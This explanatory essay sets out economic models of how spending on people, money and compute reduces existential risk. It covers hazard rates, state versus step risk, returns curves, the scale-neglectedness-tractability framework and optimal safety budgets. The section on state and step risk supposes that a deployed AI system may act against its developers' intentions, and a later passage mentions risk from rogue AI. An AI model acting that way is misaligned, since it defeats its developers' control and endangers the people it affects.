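# Production-function models of efforts to reduce existential risk

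## Inputs, outputs and what a production function for safety says

A production function is a rule that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Economists use production functions to describe how a farm, a factory or a whole country turns work and equipment into goods. Production functions can also describe efforts to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The inputs are then people, money and computing power, and the output is safety, which can be measured in several units. A government or a charity can use such a function to work out how much safety its next million dollars would buy, and whether spending the money on researchers or computers would buy more.

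Most of the difficulty is in measuring output. Modellers cannot count extinctions that did not happen the way they could count loaves of bread, so they have to decide what "more safety" means before they can say what inputs it requires.

### The input side

Take a bakery with 4 bakers and 4 ovens. The bakers are its labour, and the ovens are its capital, the equipment that people work with. Suppose its daily output of loaves, Q, follows the formula

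Q = A × L^0.5 × K^0.5

where L is the number of bakers, K the number of ovens, and A the bakery's productivity, the factor by which output rises when the inputs stay the same. With A at 100 the bakery makes 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 loaves. A better recipe that lifts A to 110 gives 440 loaves from the same staff and the same ovens.

A fifth baker adds 47 loaves, bringing the total to 447. Those 47 loaves are the marginal return to labour, the extra output from one more unit of labour while the other inputs stay fixed. A sixth baker adds only 43, because six people share four ovens. The output elasticity of labour is the percentage change in output when labour rises by 1 percent. Here it is 0.5, the exponent on L, so 1 percent more bakers means about half a percent more bread.

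Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. Doubling the bakers and ovens to eight each doubles output to 800 loaves, so the bakery has constant returns to scale. If both exponents were 0.4, doubling both inputs would multiply output by only 1.74. Even with constant returns to scale, each extra baker adds fewer loaves than the last if the number of ovens stays fixed. This distinction matters for safety work because budgets may double in a year while the number of experienced researchers hardly changes.

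The last term is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In this formula it equals 1, so if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of ovens, an owner minimizing costs will employ 1 percent fewer bakers per oven. If the elasticity were zero, each oven would need one baker, and a baker without an oven would add nothing. If it were infinite, machines could replace bakers at a constant rate, however few bakers remained.

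In a safety program, labor consists of researchers, engineers and inspectors, and capital consists of laboratories and instruments. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the main input of a leading AI company is compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. Money buys these inputs but is not strictly an input itself, and their prices may rise as the buyer wants more.

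### Self-protection, from door locks to extinction

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, gave economics its standard account of spending that lowers the probability of a loss. They called this self-protection and distinguished it from self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller if it happens. A stronger door is self-protection against burglary, while a sprinkler system is self-insurance against fire. Good brakes are both, since they prevent some accidents and make others less severe.

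In the basic model, as Courbage, Rey and Treich set it out in *Prevention and precaution*, a person with wealth w may lose an amount L. The probability of the loss, p(x), falls as the level of self-protection x rises, but at a diminishing rate. Self-protection costs c(x), and the person chooses x to maximize expected utility:

V(x) = p(x) · u(w − c(x) − L) + (1 − p(x)) · u(w − c(x))

The function p(x) is a production function for safety, with effort as the input and a lower probability of the bad outcome as the output. At the best x, the utility given up to pay for one more unit of effort equals the resulting fall in probability times the difference in utility between the good and bad outcomes. Somebody who cares only about expected wealth and stands to lose $50,000 should therefore spend until the last dollar lowers the probability by 1/50,000.

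Courbage and colleagues report that economists have found no general rule that more risk-averse people buy more self-protection, though they often do. Money spent on locks is gone even if the burglar gets in, so self-protection makes the worst outcome slightly worse. Extinction removes this complication because nobody is left to miss the money, so the utility of the bad outcome no longer depends on c(x). If we set that utility to zero, the objective simplifies to (1 − p(x)) · u(w − c(x)), and a more risk-averse planner spends at least as much as a less risk-averse one, so long as the best x is unique.

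*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire 2008) applies the idea to whole countries, which usually have no market in which to insure themselves. In its example, an island floods every other year without dikes, every 6 years with 6-foot dikes, and every 11 years with 15-foot dikes, so the yearly flood risk is 1/2, 1/6 and 1/11 respectively. Each of the first 6 feet therefore reduces the yearly risk by about 5.6 percentage points on average, and each of the next 9 feet by about 0.8. The islanders can measure these diminishing returns by counting floods, because the floods recur.

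The island can also stockpile food for the wet years, which is self-insurance. Almost nothing counts as self-insurance against extinction, because a food store or refuge that keeps enough people alive to rebuild turns an extinction into a lesser disaster. It is therefore self-protection against the existential loss.

A more serious change is that an existential catastrophe happens at most once. Islanders who build too low are flooded and then build higher. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, observed that human attitudes to risk developed through trial and error with dangers such as epidemics, earthquakes and world wars, all of which have struck many times. Humanity cannot learn from its own extinction, and surviving gives little evidence of how large the risk was. If the risk in some century was 1 percent, humanity had a 99 percent chance of surviving it; if the risk was 20 percent,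 the chance was still 80 percent. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.24 to 1. Researchers cannot fit a curve for safety to a record of outcomes as the island's engineers could, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of AI safety research removes.

### The chain from resources to probability

Modellers can learn so little from the outcome that they reason forward from the inputs. Their algebra differs, but their models contain the same sequence: resources, work done, safety produced, and probability of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a company uses compute for safety research, which adds to a stock of knowledge. That knowledge lowers the danger of every later AI system, and the model combines these dangers into a probability. Other models relate dollars directly to probability, using one curve to represent all the steps in between.

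Diminishing returns can enter at any of these links. They can enter between resources and work if a sudden rise in funding bids up the salaries of the few people who know the field. Gan assumes something similar for capability research, the research that makes AI systems more powerful, and gives it an output elasticity of one half with respect to compute, so four times the compute produces twice the speed. Returns can diminish between work and safety because sensible researchers take the most promising projects first and leave the harder ones for later, and because two teams may solve the same problem. The island's dikes show diminishing returns between safety and probability, since the tenth foot does much less than the first.

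When each link has a constant elasticity, the elasticities multiply. If 1 percent more money produces 0.8 percent more work, and 1 percent more work produces 0.5 percent more safety, the elasticity of safety with respect to money is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and doubling the budget raises safety by about 32 percent. Two modellers may agree on that figure but disagree about how much each link contributes to it. A training programme will help a great deal if hiring is the bottleneck, but much less if the problems themselves are getting harder. A modeller who estimates an overall curve from past spending and then adds a separate penalty for scarce staff counts the same scarcity twice.

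### Three ways to state the output

The simplest output is a one-off probability of catastrophe, which depends on how much society spends before the danger comes. The economist Charles Jones uses this form to ask how much to spend on reducing the danger from AI. The form suits a single decision about a single event, but it doesn't include dates, so it can't show whether a safety measure arrives in time.

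For that one needs a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard rates add up over time, and their sum is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. Gan's example is a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. It falls a little short of 12 because the later months can bring catastrophe only if the earlier ones did not. Over a short period the correction is trivial, but over ten years at the same rate H reaches 1.2, and a probability of 120 percent would be nonsense; the formula gives 70 percent. To go the other way, take H = −ln(1 − P). A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. A constant hazard that reached this total in 18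 months would run at about 0.077 a month.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a hazard rate that rises with technology and falls as society gives up consumption for safety. They also note that civilization has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. If the hazard stays at 0.2 a century, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. If it starts at 0.2 and halves every century, the total never exceeds 0.4, and the chance of permanent survival is 67 percent.

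The third kind of output is a stock of knowledge from safety research, which lowers later hazard. Gan measures this stock, S, by the protection it gives, so that the hazard equals its unprotected level times e^(−S). Each increase of ln 2, or about 0.693, in S halves the hazard. This measure lets one study carry over to later and more dangerous systems, as knowledge ordinarily does, whereas a model with only a one-off probability would have to start afresh.

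All three outputs describe the same protection, but their returns can look quite different. The table starts from a cumulative hazard of 5.545, at which catastrophe is nearly certain, and halves the hazard with each further row. Each halving takes the same addition to safety knowledge.

| Halvings of the hazard | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Fall in probability from this halving |
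|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.545 | 99.6% | – |
| 1 | 2.773 | 93.8% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 1.386 | 75.0% | 18.8 points |
| 3 | 0.693 | 50.0% | 25.0 points |
| 4 | 0.347 | 29.3% | 20.7 points |
| 5 | 0.173 | 15.9% | 13.4 points |
| 6 | 0.087 | 8.3% | 7.6 points |

Returns are constant when measured in knowledge, but they diminish from the start when measured in hazard, because each halving removes half as much as the one before. When measured in probability, they first increase and then diminish. The marginal return to knowledge is then H · e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. It peaks at H = 1, where the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain should therefore expect the first efforts to barely change the probability, but this doesn't mean that further efforts are useless. For someone who puts the risk at 20 percent, returns are already past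 their peak, so it is reasonable to assume that they diminish from the first dollar in this last link.

### State risk and step risk

A hazard rate doesn't specify what makes the danger accumulate. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized a distinction between state risk and step risk, which the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. State risk accrues with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could. Step risk accrues with each advance in technology, however fast people make it. The usual example is the transition to advanced AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call step risk "transition risk".

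Gan's model contains both kinds of hazard. A deployed AI system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use, which gives a hazard per month. Training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows gives a hazard per unit of capability gained. Suppose the monthly hazard is 0.01 and the whole advance adds another 0.5. If the advance takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.5 = 0.68, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it takes 36 months and nothing else changes, the cumulative hazard is 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, so slowing down raises the probability to 58 percent.

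The slower path also leaves 18 more months for research. If that research cuts all the hazards by a little more than a fifth, the slower path becomes as safe as the faster one, and any further cut makes it safer. Delay is in this respect an input like any other. It adds state risk, and its benefit depends on what people do with the time. In a model like Gan's, haste makes a step more dangerous because people skip safety work, which leaves a smaller stock of knowledge.

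How much risk delay adds depends on whether state risk or step risk dominates. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, Bostrom judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. If he is right, waiting before the step adds relatively little risk. Waiting adds more when the danger is mostly state risk, such as nuclear war between countries that keep their arsenals ready.

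### How large a reduction, and for how long

The phrase "a 10 percent reduction in risk" is ambiguous. From a starting risk of 20 percent, a proportional reduction of 10 percent leaves 18 percent, while an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points leaves 10 percent. When risk is high, a proportional cut in the hazard also produces a smaller proportional cut in the probability. Halving a cumulative hazard of 1.386, for example, lowers the probability from 75 to 50 percent, a cut of one third. When the probability is below about 10 percent, the two proportional cuts are nearly equal.

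How long a reduction lasts matters more than either. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every future century, it will complete an average of (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 more centuries. A programme that lowers the risk to 18 percent for the coming century alone raises the average to 0.82/0.2 = 4.1. A programme that lowers it to 18 percent in every century raises the average to 0.82/0.18, or about 4.56. Both programmes reduce the risk by a tenth while they last, but the permanent one adds more than five times as many centuries. At a starting risk of 1 percent a century, it adds over a hundred times as many, because humanity can then expect to benefit from the lasting reduction for much longer.

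The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how this changes published estimates. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost per year of human life saved by a $250 billion biosecurity programme, assuming it lowered biological risk by 1 percent. On the highest of their three estimates of the threat, the cost was between $0.125 and $5. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad added a total risk from all causes of 20 percent a century, which leaves far fewer future lives to save. The cost rose to between $50 and $200 if the reduction applied in every century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if it applied in only one.

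Thorstad makes a related complaint that a tiny reduction in cumulative risk can require a very large reduction in risk per century. Bostrom had argued that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that if the reduction is to give humanity that much extra chance of lasting a billion years, and every century is equally dangerous, the risk per century must fall to between one and two in a million. (He prints 1.6 in a million, but his equation gives 1.8.) Starting from 15 or 20 percent, that means cutting the risk per century by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

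The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that every century is equally dangerous. Thorstad largely sets aside the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which risk is high now and will soon drop to a permanently low level. Suppose a programme lowers risk from 20 to 18 percent for this century alone. If every later century carries a 20 percent risk, the programme adds a tenth of a century to the average length of the future. If there is almost no risk after this century, it raises the chance of a very long future from 80 to 82 percent, which adds 2 percent of that future's immense length to the average.

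## Choosing how returns to total spending diminish

The simplest production function for safety has a single input, x, the total money society spends on salaries, laboratories and computers. If P₀ is the risk with no spending and P(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, the output is the risk removed, P₀ − P(x). The modeller's main decision is the shape of the curve that links this output to x. Using a single total leaves out who does the work and when, but it isolates the choice of curve, which can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

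### Five curves

On a linear curve, every dollar removes the same amount of risk until no risk remains. This suits repeated tasks, such as guarding similar stores of nuclear material, where the fiftieth takes as much work as the first. The phrase "funding gap" suggests a similar picture, with money equally useful until the gap closes and useless afterwards. Dalton (2017), in *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, distinguishes talk of funding gaps from talk of "returns functions" and advises people to make clear which they are using.

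If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of a large budget removes about the same amount of risk. A logarithmic curve suits a research field whose problems range from easy to extremely hard, though explaining why requires a separate derivation.

A power law is similar, except that every doubling of spending removes about the same share of the remaining risk. We can derive it by assuming that a stock of safety knowledge, S, multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). If knowledge grows with the logarithm of spending, so that S = ε ln(1 + x), the hazard falls in proportion to (1 + x)^(−ε), and at low probabilities the risk does too. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains the "experience curve" in manufacturing in the same way. Each doubling of production tends to cut unit costs by a fixed percentage, as one would expect if the number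 of breakthroughs grows logarithmically and each multiplies the effect of the others.

On an exponential curve, each extra dollar, rather than each doubling of spending, removes the same share of the remaining risk that money can reduce. Independent inspections work the same way if each catches a fifth of the faults that the earlier ones missed. Some risk may remain however much is spent, so the curve flattens at a floor. The mitigable share, φ, is the fraction of the original risk above that floor. Jones (2025) uses this curve in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

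The S-shaped curve begins with increasing returns and ends with diminishing ones. The usual formula is the logistic, with a steepness k and a midpoint m, where an extra dollar does the most good. The curve suits efforts that achieve little until they reach a certain size.

| Curve | Remaining risk, P(x) | Marginal return | Output elasticity | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | P₀ − bx | b | 1 | Zero, reached at x = P₀/b |
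| Logarithmic | P₀ − b ln(1 + x) | b/(1 + x) | x/[(1 + x) ln(1 + x)] | None in the formula; the modeller must stop it at zero |
| Power law | P₀(1 + x)^(−ε) | εP₀(1 + x)^(−ε−1) | εx/[(1 + x)((1 + x)^ε − 1)] | Zero, approached slowly |
| Exponential | (1 − φ)P₀ + φP₀e^(−kx) | kφP₀e^(−kx) | kx/(e^(kx) − 1) | (1 − φ)P₀ |
| S-shaped | P₀(1 + e^(−km))/(1 + e^(k(x−m))) | k · P(x)/(1 + e^(−k(x−m))) | Rises above 1, then falls towards 0 | Zero, approached quickly after the midpoint |

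The elasticities refer to the risk removed. Under a power law, the remaining risk has a constant elasticity with respect to 1 + x, so increasing 1 + x by 1 percent always cuts the remaining risk by about ε percent. The formulas use 1 + x rather than x because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a pure power law would make the risk infinite with no spending.

### One observation, five forecasts

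Suppose the risk is 10 percent with no spending and 9 percent when society spends $1 billion. With x in billions of dollars, each curve can be fitted to those two values. The linear curve has b = 1 percentage point per billion. The logarithmic curve has b ln 2 = 1, so the risk is 10 − log₂(1 + x). The power law has 2^(−ε) = 0.9, so ε is 0.152. For the exponential, if half the risk is mitigable, the first billion removes 1 of the 5 mitigable percentage points, so e^(−k) is 0.8 and the risk is 5 + 5 × 0.8^x. The S-curve has one more parameter than the two values can determine. If its steepness is set to 0.5, its midpoint is at about $3.15 billion.

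| Curve | Risk at $2bn | Risk at $10bn | Risk at $100bn | Marginal return at $10bn (points per billion) | Elasticity at $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 1, then nothing | 1, then 0 |
| Logarithmic | 8.4% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Power law | 8.5% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Exponential, half mitigable | 8.2% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| S-shaped | 7.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.18 | 0.19 |

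Five curves that give the same result for the first $1 billion imply a remaining risk of anywhere from 0 to 6.9 percent at $10 billion. A second observation at $2 billion would not help to choose between the logarithmic curve and the power law, because they differ there by only about 0.05 percentage points, which nobody could detect in a risk of this kind. At $100 billion they differ by 1.6 points. Curves with similar marginal returns at one level of spending can also diverge at another. At $10 billion, the next billion reduces risk by 0.13 points on the logarithmic curve and 0.12 on the exponential, but at $100 billion the reduction is 0.014 points on the logarithmic curve and practically zero on the exponential.

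Even within one family of curves, the forecast depends on the parameters. The exponential curve through the same two values leaves a risk of 3.5 percent at $10 billion if the whole risk is mitigable, and 8.0 percent if only a fifth of it is. The logarithmic curve also has a hidden parameter, because ln(1 + x) depends on the unit of x. The full form is ln(1 + x/s), where s is the spending at which the marginal return has fallen by half. The table takes s to be $1 billion, which leaves a risk of 6.5 percent at $10 billion. If s is $100 million, the logarithmic curve through the same two values leaves 8.1 percent.

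A modeller therefore needs some reason for a curve that comes from outside the data.

### Deriving logarithmic returns from ignorance

Cotton-Barratt gave the best-known reason. Some problems need solving only once, such as proving a conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor. Suppose such a problem has a fixed difficulty D, so that it stays unsolved until total spending reaches D and is then solved. In hindsight, the graph of success against spending is a single step, but because nobody knows D in advance, the graph of expected success is smooth.

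How smooth depends on how ignorant people are. Cotton-Barratt has in mind cases where they don't know even the order of magnitude, and he offers a rough test: for no amount X do they put more than a 30 percent chance on D lying between X and 10X. If they also have no specific ideas that would make some difficulties stand out, their probabilities will form a wide, gentle hump when drawn on a logarithmic scale. He approximates the hump by a flat box. Let a be the lowest plausible difficulty and c the highest. Within the box, D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, so the chance of success by the time spending reaches x is the fraction of the box already covered:

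chance of success = ln(x/a) / ln(c/a)

The marginal return is the slope of this curve, 1/(x ln(c/a)), which halves whenever x doubles.

If the difficulty could be anything from $1 million to $10 billion, a range of four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds 7.5. An extra $1 million adds about 1.1 points when total spending is $10 million and about 0.011 points when it is $1 billion. If a solution would eliminate a 10 percent risk of extinction, each doubling lowers the expected risk by 0.75 points.

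Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the box is crude, but thinks it is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. Its premises deserve more scrutiny, because the curve describes what people believe before they start, and those beliefs change as the work goes on. Suppose researchers have spent $1 billion without success. They can rule out every difficulty below that, and the box leaves only one order of magnitude, so the next doubling has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. That chance is so high only because the box assumes that $10 billion is certain to be enough. If the researchers had started with a 50 percent credence that the problem was impossible, the next doubling would have a 6 percent chance. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of high difficulties instead of an upper limit. After x dollars have been spent without success,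 the chance of success from one more dollar is then α/x for some constant α, so each new doubling has the same chance of success, however many have failed. A Pareto distribution still assumes that some amount of money will solve the problem.

Returns can be far from logarithmic when people know that a problem is hard. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task with a predictable part that costs 1,000 units and another part of unknown difficulty. The first 1,000 units achieve nothing. If the unknown part could cost anything from 1 to 10,000 units, with the probability spread evenly over orders of magnitude, doubling spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units brings a 75 percent chance of success, and doubling it again to 4,000 adds only 12 percentage points. Returns become close to logarithmic only after most of the chance of success has been gained. A known but slow solution distorts the curve at high levels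 of spending. If people are certain that 100,000 units of routine work would solve the problem, returns may be roughly logarithmic up to that point, where the chance of success jumps to one.

So the derivation works when people know very little about a problem, and it becomes weaker with each solid fact they learn. People probably have partial knowledge of many existential risks. Nobody can say within a factor of ten what it would cost to make advanced AI safe, but people know roughly what it costs to build a vaccine factory or stock a refuge.

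### Fields that take their best projects first

Because a field contains many problems, its actual returns can be logarithmic, not just its expected returns. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of a field's problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. Under these assumptions, about as many problems cost around $10 million to solve as cost around $1 million, and solving the more expensive group costs ten times as much for the same benefit.

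He tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, the first of difficulty 1 and each 5 percent harder than the one before. If researchers take them in order of difficulty, the number solved after spending x is ln(1 + x/20)/ln 1.05, which is the logarithmic curve from the table with s equal to 20. They have solved 49 problems after spending 200 units and 80 after spending 1,000, when the marginal return is about a fifth of what it was at 200.

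Researchers who know nothing about difficulty might instead work on every problem at once. They would solve only 16 problems after 200 units and 58 after 1,000, and their marginal return would fall to about a quarter rather than a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it would fall by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems in the field, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the gap from logarithmic returns is an artefact, because it arises when the field runs out of problems, and more questions seem to arise in real fields as they grow.

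The result is less secure if researchers can also judge benefits, and so take the projects with the most benefit per dollar first. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, works out this case. Suppose the money that a field can absorb at or above a given cost-effectiveness q is proportional to q^(−α), so that excellent opportunities are scarce and mediocre ones plentiful. Spending from the top down makes the marginal return proportional to x^(−η), where η = 1/α. Most of the curves in the table belong to this family or come close to it:

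- η = 0 gives the linear curve.
- η between 0 and 1 gives a benefit that grows as x^(1−η), without limit.
- η = 1 gives the logarithmic curve.
- η above 1 gives a benefit with a ceiling. The power law in the worked example has η = 1.152 once spending is large.

The exponential curve lies outside the family because its marginal return eventually falls faster than any power of x.

Returns are therefore logarithmic only if α is exactly 1, which nothing guarantees. According to the same post, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model returns to the charities recommended by GiveWell, but treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Doubling the budget halves the marginal return when η is 1 (logarithmic returns), but lowers it by only 23 percent when η is 0.375. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt suggested that the Pareto assumption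 may suit opportunities to fund research, since there is almost no end of mediocre research to fund. He still leaned towards the logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs.

Historical evidence roughly supports a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, though the growing scarcity of easy targets may not be the only cause. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root in young ones. Under a square root, each doubling of effort raises output by 41 percent.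 If AI safety research is still a young field, a logarithmic curve understates what more money would do. However, these studies all count discoveries, drugs or people, and nobody has a comparable series for reductions in risk.

### When returns rise before they fall

Many efforts need a minimum size. When a new virus starts a pandemic, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million hardly changes the chance of vaccinating the world, because neither sum comes near the cost of making and delivering billions of doses. A laboratory has to pay for its building before it produces any results. Other efforts need enough participants. A treaty may take effect only after a certain number of countries ratify it, and a ban on a dangerous experiment may achieve little if it leaves out the three countries able to perform it.

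Returns can also rise because of how people measure the output. When the hazard starts very high, steady progress in safety knowledge produces an S-shaped curve in the probability of catastrophe, because the first halvings of the hazard barely lower that probability.

Where returns rise, concentrating money on one danger can reduce risk more than the usual advice of spreading it around. If two separate dangers each follow the S-curve from the worked example, splitting a budget of $3 billion equally removes 1.6 points from each, or 3.2 in all, while spending everything on one removes 3.7. If both followed the logarithmic curve, splitting would remove 2.6 points and concentrating only 2.0. Even on the S-curve, concentrating is no longer better once the budget is large enough to carry both efforts past the steep part. With $12 billion, an equal split removes 15 points in all, more than eliminating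 either danger entirely would.

The same curve can favour waiting. A donor with $1.5 billion removes 1.6 points by spending now, whereas $3 billion would remove 3.7, more than twice as much. The donor does better to save until the money has doubled, or to find a partner with another $1.5 billion, provided that the danger doesn't arrive first. On the logarithmic curve, doubling the money raises the benefit by only about half. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. In their model, a well-endowed funder spends to reach the steep middle of the curve straight away, while a poorer one saves to reach it later.

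The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that returns to a whole problem area most likely diminish logarithmically. It says increasing returns are more common inside a single organisation, though they may also occur at very small scales within an area. Cotton-Barratt's derivation gives this view some support. In his problem of unknown difficulty, returns follow an extreme S-curve with a single step, and averaging over the step's possible locations produces diminishing returns from the lowest level of spending at which the step might occur. Increasing returns should therefore affect a decision mainly when people have a fair idea of where the threshold lies, as they usually do for factories and treaties but rarely do for open scientific questions.

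### The curve behind scale, neglectedness and tractability

Donors who want to reduce risk often skip explicit curves and rank problems by three factors. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, and Cotton-Barratt devised a quantitative version in late 2014. 80,000 Hours adopted that version, in which

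good done per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first factor is scale, the second is tractability (80,000 Hours calls it solvability) and the third is neglectedness. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any curve. If a problem already receives x dollars, neglectedness is proportional to 1/x.

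Scoring a problem's tractability without considering total spending, x, implicitly assumes logarithmic returns. If F(x) is the share of the problem solved, tractability is proportional to x · F′(x). Treating tractability as a fixed property of the problem means setting x · F′(x) equal to a constant t, which only a logarithmic curve satisfies, F(x) = t ln x plus a constant. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, started from his model instead and used it to give tractability a mathematical meaning.

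80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* argues that the 100th person to work on a problem will probably contribute much more than the 10,000th. The size of the gap depends on how returns diminish. The ratio is 100 to 1 with logarithmic returns, 10 to 1 with square-root returns, 5.6 to 1 with η at 0.375, and 1 to 1 with linear returns. The order can reverse on the worked example's S-curve, where an extra dollar achieves 1.7 times as much on a problem that already has $3 billion as on an identical one with $100 million. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, replace neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that reflects how existing work affects the value of further work and allows for constant or increasing returns.

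Even when every problem has diminishing returns, neglectedness can be a weak guide to where an extra dollar does the most good. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that this happens when other donors are well informed, fairly rational and share one's values. Such donors will have moved their money until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, as Open Philanthropy tries to do across its own grants for global health and wellbeing. If a problem still gets little money, it is because it has few good projects. The argument is weaker for existential risk if most donors and governments care little about future generations, because someone who does care about them then has reason to expect that others have left good projects unfunded.

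The ranking method also works poorly when there is a floor below which spending on a given kind of work cannot reduce a risk. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations of this kind, gives technical research on AI alignment as an example of work that could not bring the risk from rogue AI down to about zero with any amount of money. Someone who enters the whole risk under scale and then assumes ordinary tractability has not accounted for how much of the risk the work could remove.

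A careless definition of the problem makes this worse. The post gives the example of a plan to vaccinate 100 people. An advocate then expands the problem to include 100,000 more people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The scale rises about a thousandfold, and neglectedness hardly changes. By a popular rule of thumb, the tractability of most problems varies by no more than a factor of 100, so the advocate lowers tractability by at most that much. The plan now looks at least ten times better, although the next dollar will still go to the same 100 people. The post recommends counting under scale only the part of the problem that the work could solve with unlimited money, which amounts to multiplying the original risk by φ before ranking.

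## From a returns curve to an optimal budget

A returns curve gives the risk that remains after any amount of spending. To set a budget, a planner also has to decide what the removed risk is worth and what people give up to remove it. Charles Jones did this for AI in 2025 with the exponential curve. He concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he tried, even if people placed no value on future generations. His method is easy to follow and reuse, but his published percentages contain a units error that makes them far too high for the risks he assumes.

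### Consumption now or a longer life

Jones imagines one representative person with an income y, who divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. If the person survives it, the rest of life brings a utility of V. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, and β discounts the future. AI arrives whatever the person does, and safety spending doesn't slow the growth of income.

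At the best x, one more dollar of safety costs exactly as much utility as it protects:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

The left side is the utility lost when consumption falls by a dollar. The right side is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the utility of the future at stake. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) · c puts this first-order condition in a more useful form:

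s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c) · c)

The share of income spent on safety is s, so the left side is safety spending as a fraction of consumption. On the right are the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of life. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the remaining risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01, takes the risk to be 1 percent, and values a life at 180 years' consumption:

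0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

He concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be worthwhile. The 0.01 is a guess that he calls plausible without offering evidence.

### What a life is worth

The figure of 180 comes from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to judge safety rules. Economists infer it from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. That is roughly the official figure, and about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. At this rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality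 risk of around 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the same value without a returns curve. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at a low value of $7 million per life and a high annual discount rate of 7 percent, the benefit is $646 billion. The programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. The calculation is transparent, but the 0.1 points come from their own judgement of what the measures could achieve.

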